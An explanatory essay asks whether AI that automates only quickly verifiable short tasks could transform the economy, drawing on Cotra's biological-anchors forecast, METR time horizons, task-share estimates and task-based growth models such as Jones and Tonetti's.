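# Would Automating Only Short Tasks Transform the Economy?

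## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI systems learn some kinds of work far more easily than others, depending in large part on how quickly anyone can tell good work from bad. For example, tests can show within minutes whether a piece of code works, but it may take five years to find out that a company's strategy was mistaken. Forecasters of AI's effect on the economy therefore ask what would happen if AI could do every task whose result people can check soon after it is finished, but could not run long projects, set strategy or manage an organization. Would economic growth or scientific research still speed up many times over, or would the work left to people hold the pace down?

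A product manager at a software company decides what a product should do and gets others to build it. In an ordinary week she sorts two hundred support tickets by complaint, pulls usage figures from a database, writes a specification for a new settings page and prepares slides for the sales team. Each job takes her between ten minutes and a day, and a colleague can judge the result by the evening. She also decides that the company should stop pursuing small customers, keeps an engineering lead and a sales director on speaking terms for nine months, and concludes in spring that a project begun last autumn was a mistake. Nobody can judge this second group of tasks on the day she does them. The specification belongs partly to both groups, because a reader can check within an hour that it is complete and consistent, but only the launch will show whether anybody wanted a new settings page.

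In the hypothetical, AI handles the tickets, figures, slides and drafting, while she still chooses the customers and deals with the quarrels. The report's question, applied to one worker, is whether she could then run five products instead of one or would only have a more pleasant week. The tasks AI takes over are *short-horizon tasks*, whose success or failure shows soon after she finishes them, typically within minutes to a working day.

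### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of an attempt to forecast when AI would remake the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system (the "TAI" of the title), with the human brain and biological evolution as yardsticks, and then asked when somebody could afford it. For the estimates to which she gave most weight, she multiplied three quantities:

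$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{a}$$

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", a second of experience at human pace. The last term is the number of samples the model must learn from, which grows with *P*, the number of adjustable parameters in the model; *K* and *a* are constants that Cotra estimated from existing systems. *H* is the *effective horizon length*, the average amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process to tell whether a small change to it helped or hurt on the task. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the full definition. Delayed feedback lengthens *H*, and so do noisy or rare signals. For example, an advertisement may draw its clicks within a day but still need thousands of viewers to show whether new wording works better than the old.

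Because *H* multiplies everything else, it can outweigh the other terms. Cotra applied the formula to a modest system, somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, that would learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. With *H* set at one hour, she got about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. The cost would be about $60,000 if feedback came every second and close to $2 trillion if it came after a year.

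She sorted the possibilities for a model large enough to be transformative into bands by horizon. The short band runs from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP. The medium band reaches up to 1.7 weeks, with a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The long band has a typical horizon of a year and a median of 10³⁸ FLOP, ten million times the figure for the short band. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months per attempt would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. AI trained on quick feedback should therefore become affordable many years before AI trained on slow feedback, so it matters a great deal whether AI trained on quick feedback is enough to transform the economy.

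Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty, partly because real training mixes horizons, and a small share of long episodes can raise the average a lot. If only 1% of the training data had to come from year-long episodes, the average horizon would already be more than three days. She also tried a model in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average is 15 minutes when the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years when it is 20%, and she had no firm way to choose between such values.

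### Three things called a horizon

Writers on AI use "horizon" for at least three different lengths of time: the delay before feedback arrives, the time a person needs to do the task, and the distance ahead that a plan must look. For much everyday work the three are about equal, which is probably why people run them together. They come apart in cases like these:

| Task | Delay before feedback | Time a person needs | How far the plan must look |
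|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a customer's billing question | Minutes | Minutes | Hardly at all |
| Translating a large program into another language, with automatic tests for every part | Minutes | Months | A few steps |
| Deciding whether to invest in a start-up | Years | Days | Years |
| Computing a spacecraft's route to Saturn, with a simulator at hand | Hours | Weeks | Years |
| Paying into a pension every month | Decades | Minutes | Hardly at all, since every step is the same |

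Cotra gives a toy version of the pension case, in which a robot earns its reward only after walking left for 10,000 steps. The feedback is very slow, but a model could learn the policy "keep going left" from a handful of examples. She also notes that an agent may act only at the start of a long episode, with the consequences unfolding later without its involvement, as with the start-up investment.

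The second column of times is closest to what METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, calls a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR built the measure mainly on coding tasks. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives examples at the stricter rate of 80%: GPT-4 managed tasks that take a person one minute, and the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks that take fifteen. Because the measure counts human time, a model with a time horizon of one hour need not work for an hour, and the measure doesn't show when the result of the work becomes visible. Oddly, by METR's formal definition, the people in its own experiments had a time horizon of about an hour, apparently because many gave up on hard tasks that paid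 them little.

The same group has a good example of the third length. Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years turning Facebook from a dorm-room website into a global company, but he worked on one stage at a time, programming the site, then raising money, then hiring, with at most a vague sketch of what lay beyond. A twenty-year project need not contain a twenty-year plan. (How much long work people could deliberately cut up in this way is a harder matter.)

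*H* could be short while METR's time horizon is long, because a model might learn nearly everything from second-by-second feedback and still complete tasks that take a person hours. AI Futures Project guessed that perhaps 90% of training goes into predicting the next word, with most of the rest on simple coding problems and short essays. Such work is quick and cheap to grade, and a model can practice it far more often than it could practice a long task such as founding a company. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post looking back on Cotra's forecast, treats her horizons and METR's as one quantity. It mistakenly infers from METR's results, which show AI completing tasks of an hour and more, that her shortest horizons are "ruled out".

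The hypothetical limits AI to tasks with a short delay before feedback. An AI that could do months of human work, such as translating the large program in the table, would still count as limited to short-horizon tasks if each part had its own quick check.

### What would count as transformative

Karnofsky describes transformative AI loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. A common standard is that AI is transformative if its effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra quantified this as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, and in about two years and eight months at 30%. Economists use the term *explosive growth* for rates of roughly 20 to 30% a year.

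A technology can make the world much richer without bringing the growth rate near that threshold. Suppose short-task AI doubled what everyone produces, once, and firms took fifteen years to absorb the change. Doubling over fifteen years requires growth of 4.7% a year. On top of ordinary growth of 3%, the economy would grow at close to 8% for those fifteen years and then return to 3%, but it would remain twice as large as it would otherwise have been. This is a *level gain*, a one-time rise in output that speeds growth only while it is under way. By contrast, fifteen years of growth at 30% would multiply output by about 51.

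A large enough level gain, absorbed quickly enough, can look like explosive growth for a while. The arithmetic below shows how large a one-time gain would have to be to hold total growth at each threshold, assuming ordinary growth contributes 3% a year throughout.

| Years to absorb the gain | Gain needed for 20% growth | Gain needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 times | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 4.6 times | 10 times |
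| 15 | 9.9 times | 33 times |

A doubling of output would thus reach even the lower threshold only if firms squeezed it into about four and a half years.

Research could offer a way around this, since new technologies keep adding to output and faster invention raises the growth rate itself. Karnofsky focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. To meet Cotra's threshold for this route, AI would have to make research on some potentially transformative technology much more than ten times faster, so that the technology arrived within a couple of years and then raised growth tenfold.

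### Two answers

The argument that short-task AI would not transform the economy starts from what a tenfold acceleration requires. Cotra argued that a single model achieving this on its own would have to replace people across a wide range of jobs, or act as an automated scientist that does the hardest parts of research. Either way, it would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. She suspected that evolution had honed this ability in animals over generations lasting months or years, and that training a model for it might require feedback over similar periods. She thought short-horizon models could probably automate, or make much more efficient, at least 5% of economically valuable labor, in customer service, routine coding, assistants' work and repetitive factory jobs. Even automating a far larger share might not produce a tenfold acceleration. Technology has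 already taken over most of the work that people did in 1500, chiefly farming, but this took centuries, and most people still have jobs, though in other kinds of work.

Cotra also set out much of the opposing case. Some valuable work comes in separate episodes. A venture capitalist, for example, learns about a company, decides whether to invest and moves on to the next. A model that was superhuman at that part of the job could add a lot of value while human partners maintained the long relationships. She saw similar episodes in law, consulting and medicine. If models still lacked some long-horizon skills, people might supply them, and together they might still produce enough to count as transformative. Her argument for the first answer concerned a model working "on its own", not one working for the product manager. The most suggestive precedent is OpenAI's bot for DOTA, a team battle video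 game that lasts about twenty minutes. The bot trained with a horizon of only about two minutes. Its strategy over the whole game was mediocre, but it beat strong human players, largely because its fast fighting was so good. Whether an economy resembles DOTA in this respect is very much open, since in a company, executing the wrong plan superbly may be worth nothing.

Some arguments usually listed on the optimistic side belong to a different debate, about how long AI would be limited to short tasks. Karnofsky reports that several technical reviewers of Cotra's work expected the most important tasks, perhaps all of them, to require little compute to train. Cotra herself suggested that skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones, as a model that has truly learned arithmetic can add numbers of any length. If that is right, AI will not be limited to short tasks for long. We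 still would not know how the economy would change in the meantime, and the disagreement about that is over how tightly the work left to people would constrain everything else.

### How the forecast has fared

As Karnofsky summarized it, Cotra's report gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten now judges the middle date about twenty years too late, and Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. That judgment is itself a forecast, because no such AI has arrived, but there is firmer evidence that one of the report's inputs was wrong. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result, with the same effect as adding about 30% more computation a year, and said she had researched this part least. According to figures from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends,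 the gain was nearer 200% a year. With growth in hardware and spending included, the effective computation behind the largest training runs grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold.

The same correction narrows the gap between her short and long horizons. A ten-million-fold difference in training cost takes about thirteen years of growth to cover at the expected pace and about seven at the measured pace, provided that spending on AI can keep rising as it has.

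## Estimating how much work is made of short tasks

Estimating how short-task AI would affect growth first requires the *automated share*, α, which is the fraction of all working time spent on tasks AI could take over. One can estimate α by listing the tasks people do and the hours each one takes, sorting them by how soon their results are visible, and excluding those that can't be separated from the rest of the job.

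### One job, hour by hour

We can treat the product manager's week as a small economy. The hours in this table are invented, but most of the tasks are the ones she had before.

| Task | Hours a week | Time for one instance | When the result shows | Hours AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets | 4 | Two hours | Same day | 3 |
| Pulling usage figures | 3 | Half an hour | Minutes | 3 |
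| Drafting specifications | 4 | Half a day | Same day | 4 |
| Preparing slides | 4 | Half a day | Same day | 3 |
| Answering messages | 7 | Ten minutes | Same day | 2 |
| Talking with engineers and salespeople | 11 | An hour | Weeks or months | 0 |
| Deciding what a feature should do | 2 | Two hours | Months, after launch | 0 |
| Choosing which customers to pursue | 3 | Weeks | A year or more | 0 |
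| Deciding whether to continue a project | 2 | Weeks | Months | 0 |

If a short task is one that takes no longer than a working day, 35 of her 40 hours qualify, or 88%. That includes 11 hours of talks with engineers and salespeople. Each talk lasts an hour, but nobody will know for weeks whether it worked, for example whether it kept the engineering lead from resigning. If a short task is instead one that gets feedback quickly, 22 hours qualify, or 55%.

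Some of those 22 hours depend on what she has learned in the rest of her job, so AI couldn't take them over. She can answer a message asking whether the settings page will be ready by June because she sat in a meeting on Tuesday and heard how the engineer said "probably". Five of her seven hours of messages rely on this kind of context, as do an hour of tickets from customers whose history she knows and an hour of working out what the sales team wants from its slides. AI could take over the remaining 15 hours, which makes α about 38% for her job.

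Research on the whole economy has mostly had to rely on task length because, although data on how long tasks take are patchy, data on how long it takes to get a verdict on the work barely exist. Its results are therefore more comparable to the 88% figure than to the 38% figure.

### Weighting tasks by time

The usual list of tasks is O\*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor that breaks 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. It records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes each time, so economists have used substitutes, such as how important workers say a task is. Barbers rate both cutting hair and cleaning their instruments as highly important, though they surely spend more of the day cutting hair.

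Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimated how long nearly 18,000 tasks take. They converted survey answers on frequency into times per day, counting "several times daily" as two. They then used a language model to judge which task in a pair takes longer. Finally, they solved for durations that fit those rankings and that, multiplied by frequency, add up to a normal working day. The rankings rely on a language model's output, but the team also collected data from workers in several occupations as a check.

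The choice of weights can greatly change the estimate. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and gave core tasks a weight of one and supplemental tasks a weight of a half. By that measure, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, including treatment plans, records and referrals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks fill only 16% of the therapist's hours. Across the economy, weighting by time lowered exposure for most occupations and raised it for the most exposed ones. It also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, shifting the list away from clerical jobs and toward analytical ones.

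### How workers rated AI's output

Even good time weights don't show which tasks AI can do, or whether it does worse as tasks get longer. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of the work about this. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from failing at nearly all tasks of a given length to succeeding at nearly all of them within a short time. In a "rising tide", it improves at every length at once.

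The team started from O\*NET and had GPT-4 pick the 11,768 tasks (62.6% of the list) in which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic scenarios for these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. The team had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer in at most 700 words. Workers with at least six months in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. The results so far cover 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks, with about 60,000 ratings.

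Answers scoring 4 to 6 help but need revision. A score of 7 means *minimally sufficient*, so the answer meets the minimum requirements of the task and a manager could use it without edits. An 8 matches the average worker, and a 9 is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. "Minimally sufficient" is a low bar for replacing a person, since a manager who accepted only work as good as the average employee's would reject about half the answers.

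Success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all the models gives a success rate of about 67% on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 63% at one hour, 57% at eight hours and 53% at 40 hours. In their re-analysis of METR's data, success fell about four times as steeply. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, while theirs come from across the economy. In roughly half the job families, the effect of length was too small to distinguish from zero. Average success ranged from about 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the survey covered only the paperwork and other text, not the repairs.

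The best models improved quickly, from a 60% success rate on 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. But they never reached an 80% success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes. If the trend continued, success rates would reach 88% to 97% by 2030. The team treats this projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

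The survey is limited as evidence about the hypothetical because every rating is a quick judgment. An experienced manager can tell within minutes whether a staffing plan reads like acceptable work, but not whether it will leave a hospital ward short of nurses in August. Management answers passed 56% of the time, which shows that AI can produce managers' written work but is very little evidence that it can manage. The scenarios also supplied all the context, whereas the need for context put seven hours of the product manager's week out of AI's reach. So the survey is good evidence of how well AI does the short part of a job, but almost no evidence of how big that part is.

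### Turning a time horizon into a share

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, directly estimated the share of work made up of short tasks while working out whether AI research could speed itself up. The method assumes that an AI with time horizon *h* can do every task up to that length and none longer. The share of work left to people is then the share of working hours spent on longer tasks.

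To know that share for horizons nobody has reached, Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a *Pareto distribution*, the pattern economists know from large fortunes. Each time one doubles the cut-off, the share of hours lying beyond it shrinks by the same factor. In symbols:

$$1-\alpha = S_0 \left(\frac{h}{h_0}\right)^{-k}$$

Here $h_0$ is the length at which the pattern begins, which Tadepalli sets at four hours, and $S_0$ is the share of hours in tasks longer than that. The index *k* measures how quickly this share falls as task length increases. Tadepalli's central value is 1.31, and $2^{-1.31}$ is about 0.40, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At the low end of the range, *k* = 0.52, each doubling automates only about 30%.

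In METR's set of tasks, 74% of the hours lie in tasks longer than four hours, even though three quarters of the tasks take less than 1.3 hours. (A few long tasks hold most of the hours, so counting tasks would make AI look far more capable than counting time.) Starting from that 74%, the formula gives these human-only shares:

| Time horizon | *k* = 0.52 | *k* = 1.31 | *k* = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
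| 4 hours | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 52% | 30% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 36% | 12% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 5% | 2% |

An AI that could do tasks up to four days long would leave people a quarter of working hours or almost none, depending on *k*.

The evidence for *k* is thin. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR uses experts' estimates where it lacks reliable human times, and Tadepalli kept only the 96 tasks that skilled people had completed while being timed. The estimate of 1.31 is based on the 15 tasks that took longer than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5. Starting at two hours instead gives a *k* of 0.73, and starting at one hour gives 0.52. In a true Pareto tail, *k* would be about the same for any starting point, so either the pattern does not hold at these lengths or 15 tasks are too few to show it.

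Most of the longest tasks are also missing, since only five of the 31 tasks in METR's suite estimated at eight hours or more have measured times. Leaving out long tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, so the true *k* is probably lower than 1.31 and people would keep more of the work. The highest value, 1.87, comes from 246 coding jobs in METR's study of open-source developers, but METR had asked the developers for jobs of two hours or less. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, gives 1.34. It covers a much wider range of work, but its published figures can be used to count only tasks, not hours.

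The formula also conflicts with the survey of workers, because it requires a sharp cut-off at the horizon, while Mertens and colleagues found that success declines gradually as tasks get longer. On their curve, an AI fails more than a third of one-hour tasks and succeeds at about half of week-long ones. If they are right, α is better thought of as a success rate that rises gradually at all task lengths together, and a longer horizon does not automate a new block of work. Their evidence covers far more kinds of work than METR's, so the gradual decline seems the safer assumption for the economy as a whole. Tadepalli's cut-off may still fit software and AI research, which it was meant for.

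### Why ten-minute tasks remain undone

Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them. Epoch AI's essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* treats this as a puzzle about METR's results and gives three reasons why a one-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do the economy's one-hour tasks.

The share of work left to people depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at the usual 50% success rate, but only 15 minutes at 80%. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% gave less than a minute, though METR warns that its data are too sparse for such high rates. If the same fourfold drop held, an AI with a 32-hour horizon at 50% success would have an eight-hour horizon at 80%. With *k* at 1.31, people would keep 30% of the work if 80% success were required, compared with 5% if 50% were enough.

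Horizons also depend on the type of task. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. For work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, METR's horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), so a horizon of five hours could shrink to three minutes.

The third reason is bundling, because short tasks are often hard to separate from the rest of a job. The email essay gives examples from its writer's own inbox. An AI could not answer a message about a possible job because it did not know whether he was interested or when he was free, and it could not follow up on a project because it had not heard the earlier conversation. The essay also points out that if any long task were just a string of short ones, an AI that could do every one-second task could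 run the whole economy. How far firms could redesign jobs to make the pieces separable is another question. Workers' own reports are consistent with bundling. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, 10% of those designing software handed all or nearly all of that task to AI, and the figure was below 7% for every other kind of task.

Early in 2026, a writer at Epoch AI tried to hand over three real tasks from his organization. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

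| Task | What happened | His 50% date for success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Stilted and inaccurate enough that he would sooner start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article into two publishing systems | Main text moved to one system, footnotes invented | Mid-2028 |

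These results come from one person judging three tasks with that winter's models, and models have improved since. The copying task takes him about two hours and anybody could check the footnotes in minutes, so it is short by both length and delay, yet it went worst of the three. The hypothetical rules out such failures by assumption, but not the new difficulties he expects afterward. He thought that if AI wrote better podcast questions than the staff, the hard part would become understanding them well enough to ask a good follow-up during the recording. A task list drawn up today may leave out this sort of work, because people notice it only once the rest is easy.

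*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critical essay on METR's measure, questions whether hours are a sensible unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three fifths as hard. The essay also objects that METR's benchmark contains only precisely specified tasks that a computer can check. AI does unusually well on those because developers can train on anything they can score, so the results probably overstate its abilities.

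Some readers replied that a trend can predict well without a theory behind it, as the laws relating a model's size to its performance do. The reply has some force for forecasts of when AI will improve, but α depends on the level AI has reached and on how much of the world's work looks like the benchmark. The second objection only partly applies to the hypothetical. Short-task AI is supposed to do just the tasks that a computer can check, so METR's suite is a fair sample of the right kind of work. But because the suite contains only checkable tasks, it can't be used to estimate what fraction of work is checkable. Tadepalli's *k* describes how checkable work divides between long and short tasks, and doesn't cover the product manager's 18 hours of talks and decisions.

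### A low, middle and high share

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) provide the most useful starting point for the whole economy in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*. They split O\*NET's tasks into smaller activities, so that diagnosing a broken heating system counts separately from repairing it. Three language models then classified the resulting 23,850 activities by how much judgment each needs, what physical work it involves, and whether laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. They estimate that 40.2% of US labor time goes into purely digital activities that need at most ordinary judgment and face no such rules. Professional standards, laws and, in a few cases, the need for a morally responsible human block AI from a further 19.6%. Most of the remaining two fifths or so is physical work or needs a specialist.

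The 40.2% figure differs from α partly because it counts tasks where AI could halve the time a worker spends, whether or not it could do the whole task. Some of the judgment calls it includes also have slow feedback, such as choosing what a feature should do. But the figure leaves out specialists' work that short-task AI could do because it is quick to check, such as a hard piece of programming. The three estimates below treat these problems differently.

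| Estimate | Automated share | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | AI halves the time spent on the 40.2% and does no more |
| Middle | 30% | AI takes over three quarters of that time, and the rest has slow feedback or depends on context |
| High | 60% | AI takes over all of it, and all the restricted work too once the rules are gone |

The three quarters in the middle row is a judgment. About a third of the product manager's quick-feedback hours depended on context, and removing that share instead would give 27%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that people can do roughly 35% of US tasks remotely, so 30% is at least the right size. The high figure is generous, because some of the restricted work, such as a surgeon's, is also physical.

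All three leave physical work to people, although much of it is short in the sense that matters here. For example, anyone can see within a minute whether a hotel bed is made. If short-task AI came with robots that could do this work, the share could be well above 60%. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found robots in early commercial use in warehouses and other workplaces built around them, but judged that reliable machines for construction, hands-on medical care and vehicle repair were years away.

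## Calculating the gain when the rest of the work stays human

If the product manager hands 15 of her 40 weekly hours to AI, each product still needs 25 hours from her, so she can look after 1.6 products instead of one. It makes no difference whether AI does its part in a minute or a millisecond, because her own hours limit how many products she can manage. To run five products, she would have to hand over 32 of the 40 hours, or 80%.

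Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of computers that split work among many processors. If a share *s* of a job goes *k* times faster and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

The product manager's *s* is 37.5%, so a tenfold speed-up of AI's part of her work makes her 1.5 times as productive, and an infinite speed-up makes her 1.6 times as productive.

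An economy has more ways to adjust than one person's week does. When something becomes cheaper, people can buy more of it and less of other things. Workers who lose one kind of task can take up another. Economists use a task-based growth model to quantify both adjustments.

### Building the model

In a task-based model, output *Y* depends on how much people and machines do of each of many tasks. If $y_i$ is the amount of task *i*, and all tasks matter equally, then

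$$Y=\left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, people use roughly 10 × σ percent more of it compared with the others. At σ = 0, they need tasks in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the tasks, which depends mostly on the smallest values. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and economists call the lagging ones *weak links*.

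The ceiling on what short-task AI can add follows in a few steps. Before AI, spread one unit of labor evenly over all tasks, so that every $y_i$ is 1 and output is 1. Now let AI do a share α of the tasks in unlimited quantity. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative when σ is below 1, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero. They no longer hold output back, but they can't push it up any further either. If the workers who used to do them sit idle, the remaining tasks give

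$$Y=(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those gets 1/(1 − α) times as much labor. Output rises by the same factor, and the ceiling becomes

$$Y=(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti (2026) use both exponents in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The table applies the second exponent to the low, middle and high estimates of the automated share (20%, 30% and 60%) and to two round values.

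| Automated share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 62 |

The σ = 0 column follows Amdahl's law. At the middle estimate, short-task AI could at most roughly double output, however good or cheap it becomes.

### Why the economy would stay below the ceiling

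The table assumes that everyone AI displaces finds equally productive work among the remaining tasks. If workers can't move, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is only 1/(1 − α), or 2 instead of 4 when AI does half the work, and at σ = 0 there is no gain, because extra output from the automated tasks adds nothing without more output from the others.

In two examples, Jones and Tonetti automate some tasks and hold the output of the rest fixed. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so doing all of its tasks with infinite productivity would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at lower values of σ. In the second example, AI does half of all human work, which earns about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, GDP would rise by slightly less than 20%. If the freed half of the workforce moved into the other half's jobs, with no new machines or buildings, the same model would give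 a gain of about 48%. In a distant future economy where machines do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity, output would be 3.6 times as large if the displaced workers stayed idle and 72 times as large if they all moved into the remaining 5% of tasks.

Capital can also limit the gain, because more output needs more machines and buildings, which take time to build. If existing capital does work worth 40% of output, people do the rest, and σ is 0.5 throughout, making labor four times as effective overnight would raise output to only 1/(0.4 + 0.6/4), or 1.8 times its old level. If the capital stock is also worth three and a half years of output, 5% of it wears out each year, and people invest the same share of income as before, the gain would take about 19 years to reach threefold and 35 years to reach 3.5-fold. Higher returns would probably attract more investment and shorten the wait. *Economic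 Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, varies how strongly the supply of capital responds to higher returns. In its most extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030. The increase is 21% if the supply responds a third as strongly, and 43% if any amount of capital is available at today's return.

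AI's work also has to be paid for. If AI does a task at a fraction *c* of what people now charge for it, and freed workers move, the gain after paying for the AI is

$$\left(\frac{1-\alpha\,c^{\,1-\sigma}}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

If AI does 30% of the work and σ is 0.5, the economy gains 27% when AI costs half as much as people, 67% when it costs a tenth as much and 92% when it costs a hundredth as much. AI at a tenth of the cost of people therefore achieves most of the gain that free and unlimited AI would.

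### From a level to a growth rate

A fourfold gain, the ceiling for a 50% share at σ = 0.5, adds 14.9% a year if the economy absorbs it over 10 years and 7.2% a year over 20. With ordinary growth of 3%, total growth would be about 18% or 10%. The middle share, with a twofold gain, would give total growth of 10% over 10 years or a little under 7% over 20. The high share could reach the 20% threshold for explosive growth, but only if the economy absorbed the whole 6.3-fold gain within about 12 years. These are averages, and growth in the best years would be higher because new technology usually spreads slowly at first and then quickly.

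The boom could last longer if AI kept taking over new tasks, or if faster research kept improving the work left to people. Limiting AI to short tasks, as the hypothetical does, rules out much of the first possibility. The history of automation shows how much growth that limit might prevent.

### What past automation contributed

Before anyone applied the idea of lagging tasks to AI, William Baumol observed that as factories became more productive, the economy spent a growing share of its income on services that were slow to improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) brought his argument into a model of AI and showed that growth could stay steady even when machines did nearly everything. This is because tasks that are essential but hard to improve limit growth, even when most of the economy is improving quickly.

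Jones and Tonetti try to measure this in US data. In their model, machines and people each improve at the tasks they do, and a firm switches a task to machines when machines become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity. The gain comes in later years, because the machine improves much faster than the person would have.

To separate these effects, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had done in each decade. No such record exists, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that searches and summarizes sources, to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one. For private business as a whole, the estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this implies that machines'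 productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. By this calculation, nearly all productivity growth came from using these fast-improving machines on more tasks. People's improvement at their own tasks and all other sources together added roughly nothing.

The two economists then simulated history with automation frozen in 1950. Machines improve as fast as they really did, but firms can use them only for tasks that machines already did in 1950. The work of those machines becomes so abundant and cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42% in 2023. Productivity growth falls by 87% from its actual rate of 1.2% a year. Short-task AI would be in much the same position once it had taken over every short task, because further improvements would only make those tasks better and cheaper when they no longer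 limited output.

The 87% is much less certain than the direction of the result. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, where freezing automation would have made productivity fall. If machines took over tasks half as fast as the AI system estimated, their advantage shrinks from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no lost share for private business. The loss is also smaller when automation is frozen in 1987 in a single industry, at 20% in computer manufacturing and 50% to 57% in retail, software and motor vehicles. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave a month earlier, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

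### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, new ideas improve machines, and automation speeds up the search for new ideas. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income approaches infinity shortly before 2060.

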